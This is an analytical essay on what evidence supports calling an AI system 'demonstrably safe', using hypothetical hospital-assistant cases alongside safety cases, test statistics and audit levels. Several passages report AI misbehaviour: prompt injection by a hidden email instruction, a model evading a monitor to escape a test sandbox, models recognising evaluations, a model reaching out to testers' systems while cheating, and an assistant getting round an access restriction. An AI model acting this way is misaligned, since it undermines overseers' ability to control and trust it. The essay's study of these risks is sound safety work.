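A proof about every permitted input also covers inputs chosen by an attacker. If no failing input exists, an attacker gains nothing by trying far more prompts than an ordinary user. For the proven property, engineers no longer need to separate accidents from attacks. The 32-byte rule protects the memory whether a very long name comes from a patient or a hacker.

The separation returns as soon as an assumption fails. An ordinary user will seldom send a file larger than 64 MB, but an attacker who reads the theorem will try it first. The hospital can reject large files, but other assumptions, such as that the hardware works correctly, are harder to enforce.

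*Science of Safe AI* lists "safety with respect to adversaries" as one of three types of safety, alongside safety with respect to the system's state and to the people who interact with it. This is a notable change, because the workshop grew out of the National Science Foundation programme that had excluded research on defending against adversaries.

Case 3, in which an email with hidden instructions makes the assistant leak patient records, shows why it is important to choose the right property to prove. A proof that the hospital's email software never crashes wouldn't prevent the leak, because the attacker's email is well formed and the software handles it normally before the assistant obeys it.

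A more useful property would be that the assistant never sends email to an address outside an approved list. The vendor could put a small program between the assistant and the mail server to check each address, and prove that the program lets no message through to any other address. The proof would cover anything the assistant might try to send, so it would hold whether a hidden instruction, a model error or a clerk's typo had produced the wrong address, and it wouldn't require a mathematical definition of "hidden instruction".

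This would stop the leak in case 3 if email were the only way out. But the assistant can also run code and might be able to send the records to a website, so the vendor would have to prove the same thing about every connection to the outside world. The list would block a referral letter to a new clinic until somebody approved the address, and it wouldn't stop an email that told the assistant to change a dose.

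### Hostile people

Case 4, in which a user asks for malicious software and gets it, is much harder to state as a theorem. An honest user and a criminal can ask for the same program in the same words, and the harm depends on what the user does next, so no specification based only on the request and the program can distinguish between them.

The developer could demand a guarantee that holds whatever the user does next. As Narayanan and Kapoor argued about biological weapons, the assistant would then have to refuse honest users too, including most people who want help with programming. Or the world model could include an estimate of the probability that a user is a criminal. If 1 request in 100,000 for a program that encrypts files came from a criminal, the developer could judge the risk small enough to let the assistant answer. But a helpful assistant would attract more criminals, so the estimate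 could be wrong within weeks, and a proof built on it would be no more reliable.

Some narrower guarantees are possible. If the assistant could only fill in names and dates in 40 standard letters, the vendor could prove that it never writes malicious software. The hospital would lose most of what it bought the assistant for, but that restriction might be sensible for a terminal in a public waiting room.

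Proofs about security can protect people who mean harm. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, describe how Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. One of these is forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a user's keys today can't use them to read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the chip that people have to trust. Chaudhuri and colleagues write that such a proof rules out "every bug or attack" that would violate the properties. This protects everyone who uses the code, including burglars planning a break-in. The proof is working as intended when it protects them, because the specification covers who can read a message, whatever the message is for.

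Proofs can do more about case 4 when they cover the software on the victim's computer. Malicious software often gets into a computer through a memory error in a library that reads files. If the victim's computer runs a library with a proof that no input can cause such an error, and the proof's assumptions hold there, malicious software cannot get in this way, regardless of who wrote it or which assistant helped.

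## What demonstrable safety means

To demonstrate something is to show the evidence for it to someone entitled to doubt it. A vendor that calls its hospital assistant "demonstrably safe" is therefore promising evidence and accepting responsibility for providing it. The evidence can fall well short of proof, and whether it is good enough depends on exactly what the vendor is claiming.

### Who has to convince whom

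A system can be safe without being demonstrably safe. A commenter on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* imagines a metal rod that meets a safety standard for use in a car, and the same rod in a world where the standard doesn't exist. The car is equally safe in both worlds, but the commenter thinks it would be foolish to use the rod without the standard. Similarly, an untested assistant may be excellent, but the hospital has no good reason to rely on it.

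The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence either way. If a vendor can call its assistant safe until somebody finds a danger, a vendor that never looks for dangers has an advantage. The term "demonstrably safe" requires the vendor to show safety first, so missing tests count against it. In 2025 the US commerce department told its AI centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which instead puts the burden on whoever is warning of a danger.

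The doubter must also be able to follow the evidence. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes a British defence standard that asks for a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case". A hospital might receive 10,000 pages of test logs and have nobody who can tell whether they show that the system is safe.

### Four claims of rising strength

Suppose the hospital asks whether the assistant will delete patient records by mistake, as in case 1. The vendor could make any of four claims, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

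| Claim | What would support it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| We have seen no wrong deletions | Records of past use | Perhaps nobody looked, or few customers let the assistant delete files |
| It passed our deletion tests | The tests and their results | The test files may look nothing like the hospital's |
| It will not delete the wrong records at your hospital | Tests or operating data from similar use, and a reason to expect that use to stay similar | A failure too rare for the tests to find, or a change in use |
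| It cannot delete the wrong records | A proof, or a barrier such as giving the assistant only a copy of the files | A false assumption, such as that nobody will change the assistant's permissions |

Advertising tends to give customers the impression that an AI assistant won't fail, when the vendor may only have evidence that it passed some tests. No number of tests can show that a system will never fail in use, but testers can use the results to calculate a rate that failures probably don't exceed.

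### What 10,000 clean tests show

Suppose the vendor runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures. The tests are independent and drawn at random from the hospital's real requests. If the assistant fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of 10,000 clean tests is

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. If the true failure rate were any higher, a clean run would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call 3 in 10,000 the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives an approximation of this bound.

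A rate of 3 in 10,000 still means about 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate could be much lower, even zero, but the hospital can't establish that from 10,000 tests. Lowering the bound to 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure among the original 10,000 would raise the bound to about 4.7 in 10,000.

The bound is only as reliable as the vendor's choice of tests. If the vendor reworded each of 100 real requests 100 times, it has 10,000 tests but perhaps little more information than 100 would give. With 100 tests and no failures, the bound is about 3 in 100.

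The vendor also has to report every run. An assistant that fails an average of 3 times in 10,000 trials has about a 5% chance of completing a run of 10,000 without a failure. A vendor that tests 20 such assistants has about a 64% chance that at least one will have a clean run, and can then advertise that assistant as having no failures.

Even a correctly calculated bound on the failure rate can stop applying when use changes. Suppose the vendor tested dose summaries on adult wards, where the assistant never fails, and the hospital then opens a children's ward, where it gets 1 summary in 100 wrong. If a tenth of all requests now come from that ward, the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, more than three times the vendor's bound.

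The bound also doesn't limit how often an attacker can make the assistant fail, because it is an average over ordinary requests. An attacker can search for a request that causes a failure and keep reusing it.

### Evidence from the road

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably the company best known for using the phrase "demonstrably safe". Its December 2025 post *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* supports the phrase with more than 100 million miles driven without a human at the wheel. In an earlier study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025) compared 56.7 million of those miles with estimates of how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused suspected serious injuries.

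This is a more specific claim than most AI companies make. It names the harm, the places and the standard of comparison, which is a human driver. American regulators also require companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, so outsiders can check some of the numbers.

Operating data can include events that nobody thought to test, such as a sofa falling off a lorry, and show how often they happen. But serious events are rare, so data on them accumulate slowly. American roads have roughly one death per 80 million miles driven. Even if nobody had died in 56.7 million miles of driverless travel, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would have been about one per 19 million miles, four times the human rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the driverless rate is no higher than the human rate would take about 240 million miles without a death.

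The road data have the same limits as the 10,000 tests. Miles driven in Phoenix are poor evidence about driving in snow, and miles driven with last year's software are weaker evidence about this year's version. A low crash rate is no evidence about whether a hacker could take control of the cars.

A hospital assistant would be harder to judge from its record. People notice when a car hits something, but a wrong dose may look like the patient's illness getting worse. A vendor that reports a million uses and no wrong doses should also explain how anyone would have noticed one.

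### A safety case against accidents

A safety case connects evidence like this to a claim about a particular system in a particular place. It breaks this main claim into claims small enough to support with evidence. It also includes an argument for why the main claim is true if the smaller ones are.

The vendor could write a simple safety case for case 1. Its main claim might be that the assistant will permanently destroy patient records in no more than 3 in a million clear-out jobs at this hospital. Three smaller claims would support it.

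- The assistant deletes a patient's records in at most 3 in 10,000 jobs. The evidence is the 10,000 clean tests.
- The hospital keeps deleted files for 30 days, somewhere the assistant can't reach. The evidence is an inspection of its backups and permissions.
- Staff notice a missing record within 30 days 99 times out of 100. The evidence is the hospital's log of earlier mistakes.

The argument is that a record is permanently lost only if the assistant deletes it and nobody notices in time. Multiplying the two probabilities, 0.0003 and 0.01, gives a chance of 3 in a million per job. If the hospital runs 20,000 of these jobs a year, it should expect to lose records about once every 17 years.

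The mistake is easier to find because the calculation is easy to follow. The assistant is probably most likely to delete the files of patients who left years ago, because they look like clutter, and staff are least likely to notice within a month that those files are gone. If staff notice only half of these deletions in time, the hospital could lose records three times a year. The argument would fail even if all the evidence were accurate, because the log of earlier mistakes covered different files.

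### A safety case against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a hypothetical developer would have to show about deliberate misuse of its AI assistant. The assistant in the example is capable enough to help someone do serious damage, so the developer can't use the simplest argument, which is that the assistant lacks that ability. The developer has to show instead that its safeguards reduce the risk of misuse enough.

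The developer first turns a vague promise of low risk into a number, such as an expected amount of damage per year. It also needs a threat model, which in the example covers novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Experts then write a set of harmful requests that such a person might make. The developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to try to get past its safeguards and obtain useful answers to these requests. It records how long each member takes and how many requests the assistant fulfils. It also grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards.

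Banning testers' accounts would keep interrupting the testing, so the developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long a ban actually delays someone. The result is an estimate of how much effort a novice would need to get a given amount of help.

The next step estimates whether that effort would put people off. Without safeguards, a certain amount of help takes a novice *t* days to get. If evading the safeguards takes another *E* days, the novice reaches the same chance of success only after *t* + *E* days, and some people will have given up by then. The expected damage per year is

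*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend. The developer calculates *R* with the assistant and without it, and the difference is the risk the assistant adds.

Suppose, for example, that 20 people a year attempt some kind of attack. Ten give up after 50 days and the other ten after 200. The red team finds that an attacker who wants 50 days' worth of help must spend 150 extra days getting past the safeguards, so only the more patient group gets that much.

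| | Chance of success after 50 days | Chance of success after 200 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.5% | 0.05 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.6 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0% | 1% | 0.1 |

Without safeguards the assistant adds 0.55 successful attacks a year, and with them it adds 0.05. If each attack does $100 million of damage, the added risk falls from $55 million a year to $5 million. A developer with a limit of $10 million could release the assistant with its safeguards but not without them.

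That result can go out of date in a day if somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on every request, because the last row of the table then becomes the row above it. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release, and fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In their simulation, the risk took three months to cross the limit after such a jailbreak appeared, because attacks of this kind take a long time to prepare. They chose the one-month deadline arbitrarily, and the three-month figure depends on the simulation's inputs.

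Clymer and colleagues call their model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and say that some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose cautious values for the parameters. Many branches of their argument also rest on expert judgment, such as the estimate of how many people attempt such attacks, and putting that estimate into a formula won't make it more convincing to someone who doubts it.

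The method may not suit case 4, in which a user asks for malicious software and gets it, because a response that takes a month would come too late if the user needs only an afternoon. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave harms that happen quickly as an open question.

Measurements of effort also show how much safeguards still need to improve. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers took to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold improvement. But every system they tested remained vulnerable. Several hours of skilled work is a small obstacle if the person who does it then shares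 the method with everyone else.

### Tests that a model can recognise

Both safety cases depend on the assumption that the assistant behaves in tests as it does in use. Clymer and colleagues thought this was reasonable in 2025, partly because language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety tests. They also thought a model was unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novice attackers, which may still be right.

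The first of those reasons looks weaker now. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report for Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's accompanying blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), adds that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

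Some models suspect that they are being tested. According to a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

A model that suspects a test may or may not behave better because of it. Suppose one does, and it suspects a test in 96% of 10,000 clean runs. Only the other 400 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The 95% upper bound for that behaviour is about 75 in 10,000, which is 25 times the vendor's figure of 3 in 10,000. The difference is smaller if the model also suspects a test in most of its real work, so developers need to measure how often it does so there too.

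Monitoring a model does not guarantee that its misbehaviour will be caught. AISI tested this by telling models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts escaped without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs.

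The monitor still caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. For case 5, in which the assistant gets around an access restriction, this suggests that a monitor is worth having but the vendor shouldn't base its whole safety case on one.

A model can also get a good score by cheating. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the number of attempts found as a lower bound because the monitor may have missed some. In one badly configured test that was impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. A vendor that reports only the final score would leave out such behaviour, even though it matters more to the hospital than whether the model passed.

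### Safety scores that track ability

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues tested whether benchmarks described as measuring "safety" measured anything different from general ability. They gave many models a single capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the models' results on each safety benchmark matched that score. Many benchmarks matched it closely, which makes safetywashing easy, because a larger model can score higher on "safety" without any safety work.

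A benchmark that tracks ability can still be useful. If a more capable assistant gets fewer doses wrong, patients are safer, whether the developer was trying to improve safety or arithmetic. The score is misleading when the developer uses it as evidence about a different danger, because the same improvement in ability could make the assistant more useful to the criminal in case 4.

Ren and colleagues tested the models of 2024, when some benchmarks, including some that measured resistance to jailbreaks, already had little to do with general ability. Scores on AISI's later measures don't simply rise with capability either. Its testers time how long it takes to find a jailbreak, which depends on the safeguards, and its monitoring results for 2026 got worse as models became more capable. A hospital that sees a rising safety score should ask whether a model with no extra safety work would have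 scored as well.

### Who gets to see the evidence

A developer that chooses its own tests can also choose which results to publish, so its evidence is more convincing if an outsider has examined it. Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage couldn't have caught the Hugging Face hack, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo Research evaluates AI models, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but it seems right about this hack.

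In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

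A developer can redact much of an outside assessment without having the power to veto it. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

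METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This is decent evidence of METR's independence. Still, METR's reports demonstrate safety mainly to METR itself, because other people can't examine the redacted evidence and have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment.

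Redactions don't always matter this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Money could also affect an assessor's independence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that depends on a company for access has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

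OpenAI announced its own programme in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

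Each assessor examines only part of OpenAI's work. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods used to align or control them, according to the organisation's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its assessment. Without such an explanation, readers couldn't tell whether the assessors had found no problem or hadn't been able to look for one.

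Assessors need more than access to produce a convincing assessment. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed in EconoTimes that they also need expertise and tests that other people can repeat. The hospital would need an assessor who had all of this and had studied how the hospital itself uses the assistant. METR's reports on Anthropic cover catastrophic risks, and Apollo Research and Transluce study how models behave towards the people who control them, so a nurse couldn't tell from good results from all three organisations whether to trust a dose.

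## Proposals for a clearer vocabulary

Some proposals offer narrower words than "safe" and "secure". Others grade the evidence behind a claim, or replace the one-word claim with a longer one. The narrower words cover accidents and attacks fairly well, but the proposals that define them still classify deliberate misuse differently. The longer claim is the most useful option, because people can use it without agreeing on what "safety" means.

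People in the field want clearer terms. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks a standard taxonomy ninth for cost-effectiveness. It notes that "AI security" can mean protecting AI systems from hackers or the effects of advanced AI on national security. "Alignment" can likewise mean alignment with one user or with the values of a whole society.

### Splitting a word

In *AI Security*, the security technologist Schneier (2026) divides the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI. He doesn't define these phrases, but presumably they mean protecting AI systems from attackers, using AI to protect other things, and protecting people from what AI does or helps others to do.

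This would have prevented some of the confusion over Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute works largely on security from AI, while the experts whom Axios interviewed took "AI security" to mean security of AI. At the hospital, the email with hidden instructions in case 3 is a failure of security of AI. The malicious software in case 4 and the bypassed restriction in case 5 both concern security from AI, although only the first has a criminal behind it. Security from AI could even include the records deleted by mistake in case 1. The phrases are good enough for Schneier, who wants researchers to know which topic they are working on, but a hospital choosing a product would need more detail.

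The Chinese word *ānquán* means both safety and security. Zhao proposes keeping it for safety and using *ānbǎo* for security. Chinese speakers already use *ānbǎo* for protecting people and property, as in the name of an arrangement between China's embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese businesses there. He rejects *ānfáng* for security because it makes people think of burglar alarms and surveillance cameras. His glossary puts resistance to abuse under AI security, so case 4 would probably fall under *ānbǎo*.

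English already has the separate words "safety" and "security", and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* proposes distinguishing them by intent. This would help only if people used the words consistently.

### Adding a qualifier

*Science of Safe AI* summarises discussions among researchers who couldn't find one concise definition of safety, so they sorted the definitions they had. Safety "with respect to system states" means that a system stays out of bad situations. These can be concrete, such as a drone hitting the ceiling, or as vague as in the requirement that "bad things do not happen".

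Safety with respect to adversaries means that the system withstands people who try to make it fail. One version defines this relative to a stated model of attack, which is useful because the speaker has to describe the attacker.

Safety with respect to people mostly concerns whether users understand what a system will do and where its limits are, though the term sounds as if it means that nobody gets hurt. On this view, a model that reaches the right answer for the wrong reasons is unsafe. The idea suits case 2, in which a nurse relies on the assistant for a dose. The assistant would have been safer in this sense if it had warned the nurse that it was bad at doses, even if its arithmetic were no better.

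Case 4 has no obvious place in this grouping. A user who simply asks for malicious software isn't trying to make the assistant fail and may understand its limits well. The victims never interact with the assistant. A developer could call "the assistant has written malicious software" a bad state, but would then have to define malicious software precisely enough to test for it.

The researchers agreed that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but could do real harm in the home of someone who needs assistance. So a vendor that calls a system "safe with respect to system states" still has to describe where it will be used and who will be around it.

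### Returning to engineering terms

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers borrowed words from safety and security engineers without keeping their meanings. She separates safety from security by the direction of harm. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, while a threat is an event that could damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A threat can also count as a hazard, so a safety assessment can include attacks.

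Her most distinctive argument is that alignment isn't safety. Making a system do what people want is an ordinary design requirement, and a system that meets it can still hurt someone. She gives the example of a self-driving car that has to get into the correct lane before a turn. A separate safety requirement forbids it to enter that lane if doing so would make another driver brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that gets into the correct lane by forcing another driver to exceed that limit meets the design requirement but violates the safety requirement.

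This makes case 4 fairly easy to classify. It is a safety problem in Khlaaf's sense, because the assistant did what its user wanted and doing so caused the harm.

She also objects to how AI developers use "red teaming". In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. AI developers use it for probing a model for harmful answers, which she thinks is closer to boundary or stress testing. A hospital that reads "red-teamed" in a brochure could wrongly assume that someone had tested whether the vendor would notice a break-in.

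Khlaaf's main proposal is borrowed from driverless cars. Their engineers write an "operational design domain", which describes the conditions the car is designed for. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. She would have AI developers describe the application, the users, the ways into the system, the assets at stake and the groups of people the system might treat unfairly. They would then assess the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation regulators similarly approve particular aircraft designs rather than aircraft in general.

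The hospital would get one assessment for drafting letters and another for clearing out files. If nobody had assessed dose calculations, the gap would be obvious before a nurse asked the system to calculate a dose. The method helps less against criminals, who have no reason to stay within the intended use. It also doesn't provide the probabilities of failure. Khlaaf explains that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns, so estimating how often it will fail remains an open problem.

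Applied to the hospital, the three sets of terms give these answers.

| | Schneier's phrases | *Science of Safe AI* | Khlaaf's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: deleted records | Perhaps security from AI | System states | Safety |
| Case 2: wrong dose | Perhaps security from AI | System states, and people if the assistant didn't explain its limits | Safety, though outside the intended use |
| Case 3: hidden instructions | Security of AI | Adversaries | Security, and a hazard for a safety assessment to include |
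| Case 4: malicious software | Security from AI | Unclear, unless the user attacks a safeguard first | Safety |
| Case 5: access restriction bypassed | Security from AI | System states | Safety, if the folder is outside the system |

### Grading the evidence

The hospital cannot learn from any of these terms how hard anyone looked for problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, for outside audits of the companies that build the most advanced AI. Brundage, the lead author, co-founded AVERI, which he describes in *The Launch of AVERI* as a non-profit think tank that wants such audits to become effective and universal.

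| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditors get | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Access to several versions of a model through its programming interface, and a little internal information | Abilities that are hard to draw out of the model, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Deeper access to important systems, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews with staff | Problems in anything they didn't sample, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
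| AAL-3, high | Several years; perhaps several million dollars a year | Full access to models and training data, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Extremely sophisticated deception, or tampering in the hardware supply chain |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, short-notice inspections, tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Completely new ways of cheating |

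Brundage and colleagues illustrate the differences between the levels with example conclusions for each. At AAL-1, auditors might report that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they might report that they had repeated the company's own tests of the model's abilities and that the company had followed its release rules. At AAL-3, they could rule out undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

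In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed more research, and the group guessed that both could be ready in 2027 if investment began soon.

A level such as AAL-3 measures the auditors' confidence in their conclusion. They could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, so a vendor that advertised "AAL-3" as a safety rating would mislead its customers.

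The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. All five cases fit in this list without anyone having to decide which of them count as "safety". Case 4 is misuse, case 3 is mostly information security, and the other three are unintended behaviour.

The hospital's main difficulty is that these audits concern the developer. Brundage and colleagues warn that a small change, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can alter the risk even when the model stays the same. An excellent audit of the developer may therefore be poor evidence about an assistant that the vendor has since allowed to delete files.

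Even the name of the levels is ambiguous. Somebody had already used "AI Assurance Level" with a very different meaning, which was discovered only after most of the paper was finished. AAL also stands for Authenticator Assurance Level, which describes how strongly a login system checks users' identities.

### Writing out the whole claim

People who work on assurance usually want to know more than whether a system is safe. Zhao asks what the claim is, where the system's boundary lies, which class of risk the claim concerns and what evidence supports it. Brundage and colleagues say that a certificate should specify the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and should lapse or drop to a lower grade if those conditions change. A claim about misuse also needs a threat model.

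Under these proposals, a full claim includes the system and version, the use, the harm, the people the vendor assumes to be hostile or careless, the evidence, who checked it, and when the claim expires. A vendor whose brochure says "Our assistant is safe" could replace that sentence with the two claims below, whose details are invented.

| | Accidents (case 1) | Deliberate misuse (case 4) |
|---|---|---|
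| System and version | Version 4.2, with permission to delete files | Version 4.2, with the vendor's request filter switched on |
| Use | Clearing out duplicate files on the adult wards | Anything a member of staff can type |
| Harm | Deleting a patient's records | Writing malicious software that works |
| People | Clerks who may be careless but mean no harm | A hostile employee with a login, no programming experience and eight hours to spend |
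| Claim | At most 3 in 10,000 jobs go wrong, with 95% confidence | At most 1 in 10 such people would succeed, with 95% confidence |
| Evidence | 10,000 jobs drawn at random from the hospital's requests, with no wrong deletions | 30 testers who fit that description, none of whom succeeded |
| Who checked it | A testing firm that the hospital chose and paid, and that saw every run | A security firm that the vendor chose and paid |
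| Expiry | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the vendor changes the model or the hospital uses it on other wards | 1 March 2027, or sooner if anyone publishes a jailbreak that works on this version |
| Not covered | Wrong doses, hidden instructions and deliberate harm | Programmers, outsiders and anyone who spends longer than eight hours |

The claim about misuse is much weaker, and calling the system "safe" would have hidden this. None of the 30 testers succeeded, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of success is about 9.5%, and the vendor can't honestly claim a chance much below 1 in 10. To support the same figure for misuse as it gives for accidents, 3 in 10,000, it would need about 10,000 testers and 80,000 hours of their time. Even then, the figure would apply only to people like the testers.

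Each claim covers only one of the five cases, so the hospital would need three more claims. In a claim about case 5, the row for people should also list the assistant, because it looked for a way round the restriction.

A full claim also gives a customer or regulator something to enforce. In *ToB NTIA Comments*, a response to questions from a US government agency, Trail of Bits says that accountability practices can work without legal standards only to the extent that they assess claims developers have already specified and can be held to.

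### What clearer claims cost

The obvious drawback is length, since each claim in the table takes nine rows and "Our assistant is safe" takes four words. In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, a single accuracy score helped buyers a lot. The vendor could put one line at the top, such as "Deletes patient records in at most 3 in 10,000 clear-out jobs; claim expires 1 June 2027", and the rest underneath.

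Another obstacle is that laws have already fixed some meanings. In California, the theft of a model's weights can be a "critical safety incident" even if the company classes it under security in its own glossary. Zhao faces the same problem with China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law, whose Chinese titles both contain *ānquán*. He would leave official names alone and have authors add his term in a note at first use. This is sensible, but readers would have to learn two vocabularies.

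Translation can also undo a distinction, as it does in Zhao's paper, which is about keeping such concepts apart. In the Chinese version, he mostly writes *wùyòng* for the foreseeable misuse that safety engineers consider and *lànyòng* for the abuse that security engineers try to stop. The English version uses "misuse" for both, which loses the distinction between good-faith misuse and abuse that European standards bodies worked hard to establish.

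Developers also gain from vagueness. The claim that a system is "safe" is hard to disprove, but a customer can show that it failed in 1 job in 100 when the vendor promised 3 in 10,000. Developers have one good reason to withhold some details, though. A hostile employee could learn from the misuse claim above that nobody tested what happens after eight hours. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a shortened or redacted report while their boards, and in some cases regulators, see the full version.

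A precise claim can also mislead if the vendor chooses what it covers. A vendor could pay an assessor to test only how well the assistant drafts letters, then print the assessor's name in the brochure. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake such limited findings for a broader endorsement. Her firm sells AI assessments, but the warning is fair. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

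The best remedy is for the buyer to choose which harms to ask about. The hospital could list all five cases in its request for bids and ask each vendor to fill in the rest of the form. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits of the frontier AI they buy, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

### Which proposals have users

No standard, law or company seems to have adopted Schneier's three phrases, which are less than a month old, or *ānbǎo* as a general term for security in computing. Zhao offers his term for trial use and expects it to die out if it doesn't help. The grouping in *Science of Safe AI* also has no obvious users outside that report.

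Trail of Bits published Khlaaf's paper in March 2023. A week later, the company's *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023) announced a practice that combines safety and security methods to assess AI systems. Engineers were already using operational design domains for driverless cars, but Khlaaf's extension of them to general-purpose AI is much less established.

Nobody seems to use the AI Assurance Levels by name, although the outside assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI do some of what AAL-2 requires. The full claim is less common than parts of it. Waymo, for example, names the harm, the cities and the human drivers it compares its cars with. Desai reports that AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and the AI Underwriting Company have announced a joint assessment of AI agents that includes retesting every quarter, which is rather like an expiry date.

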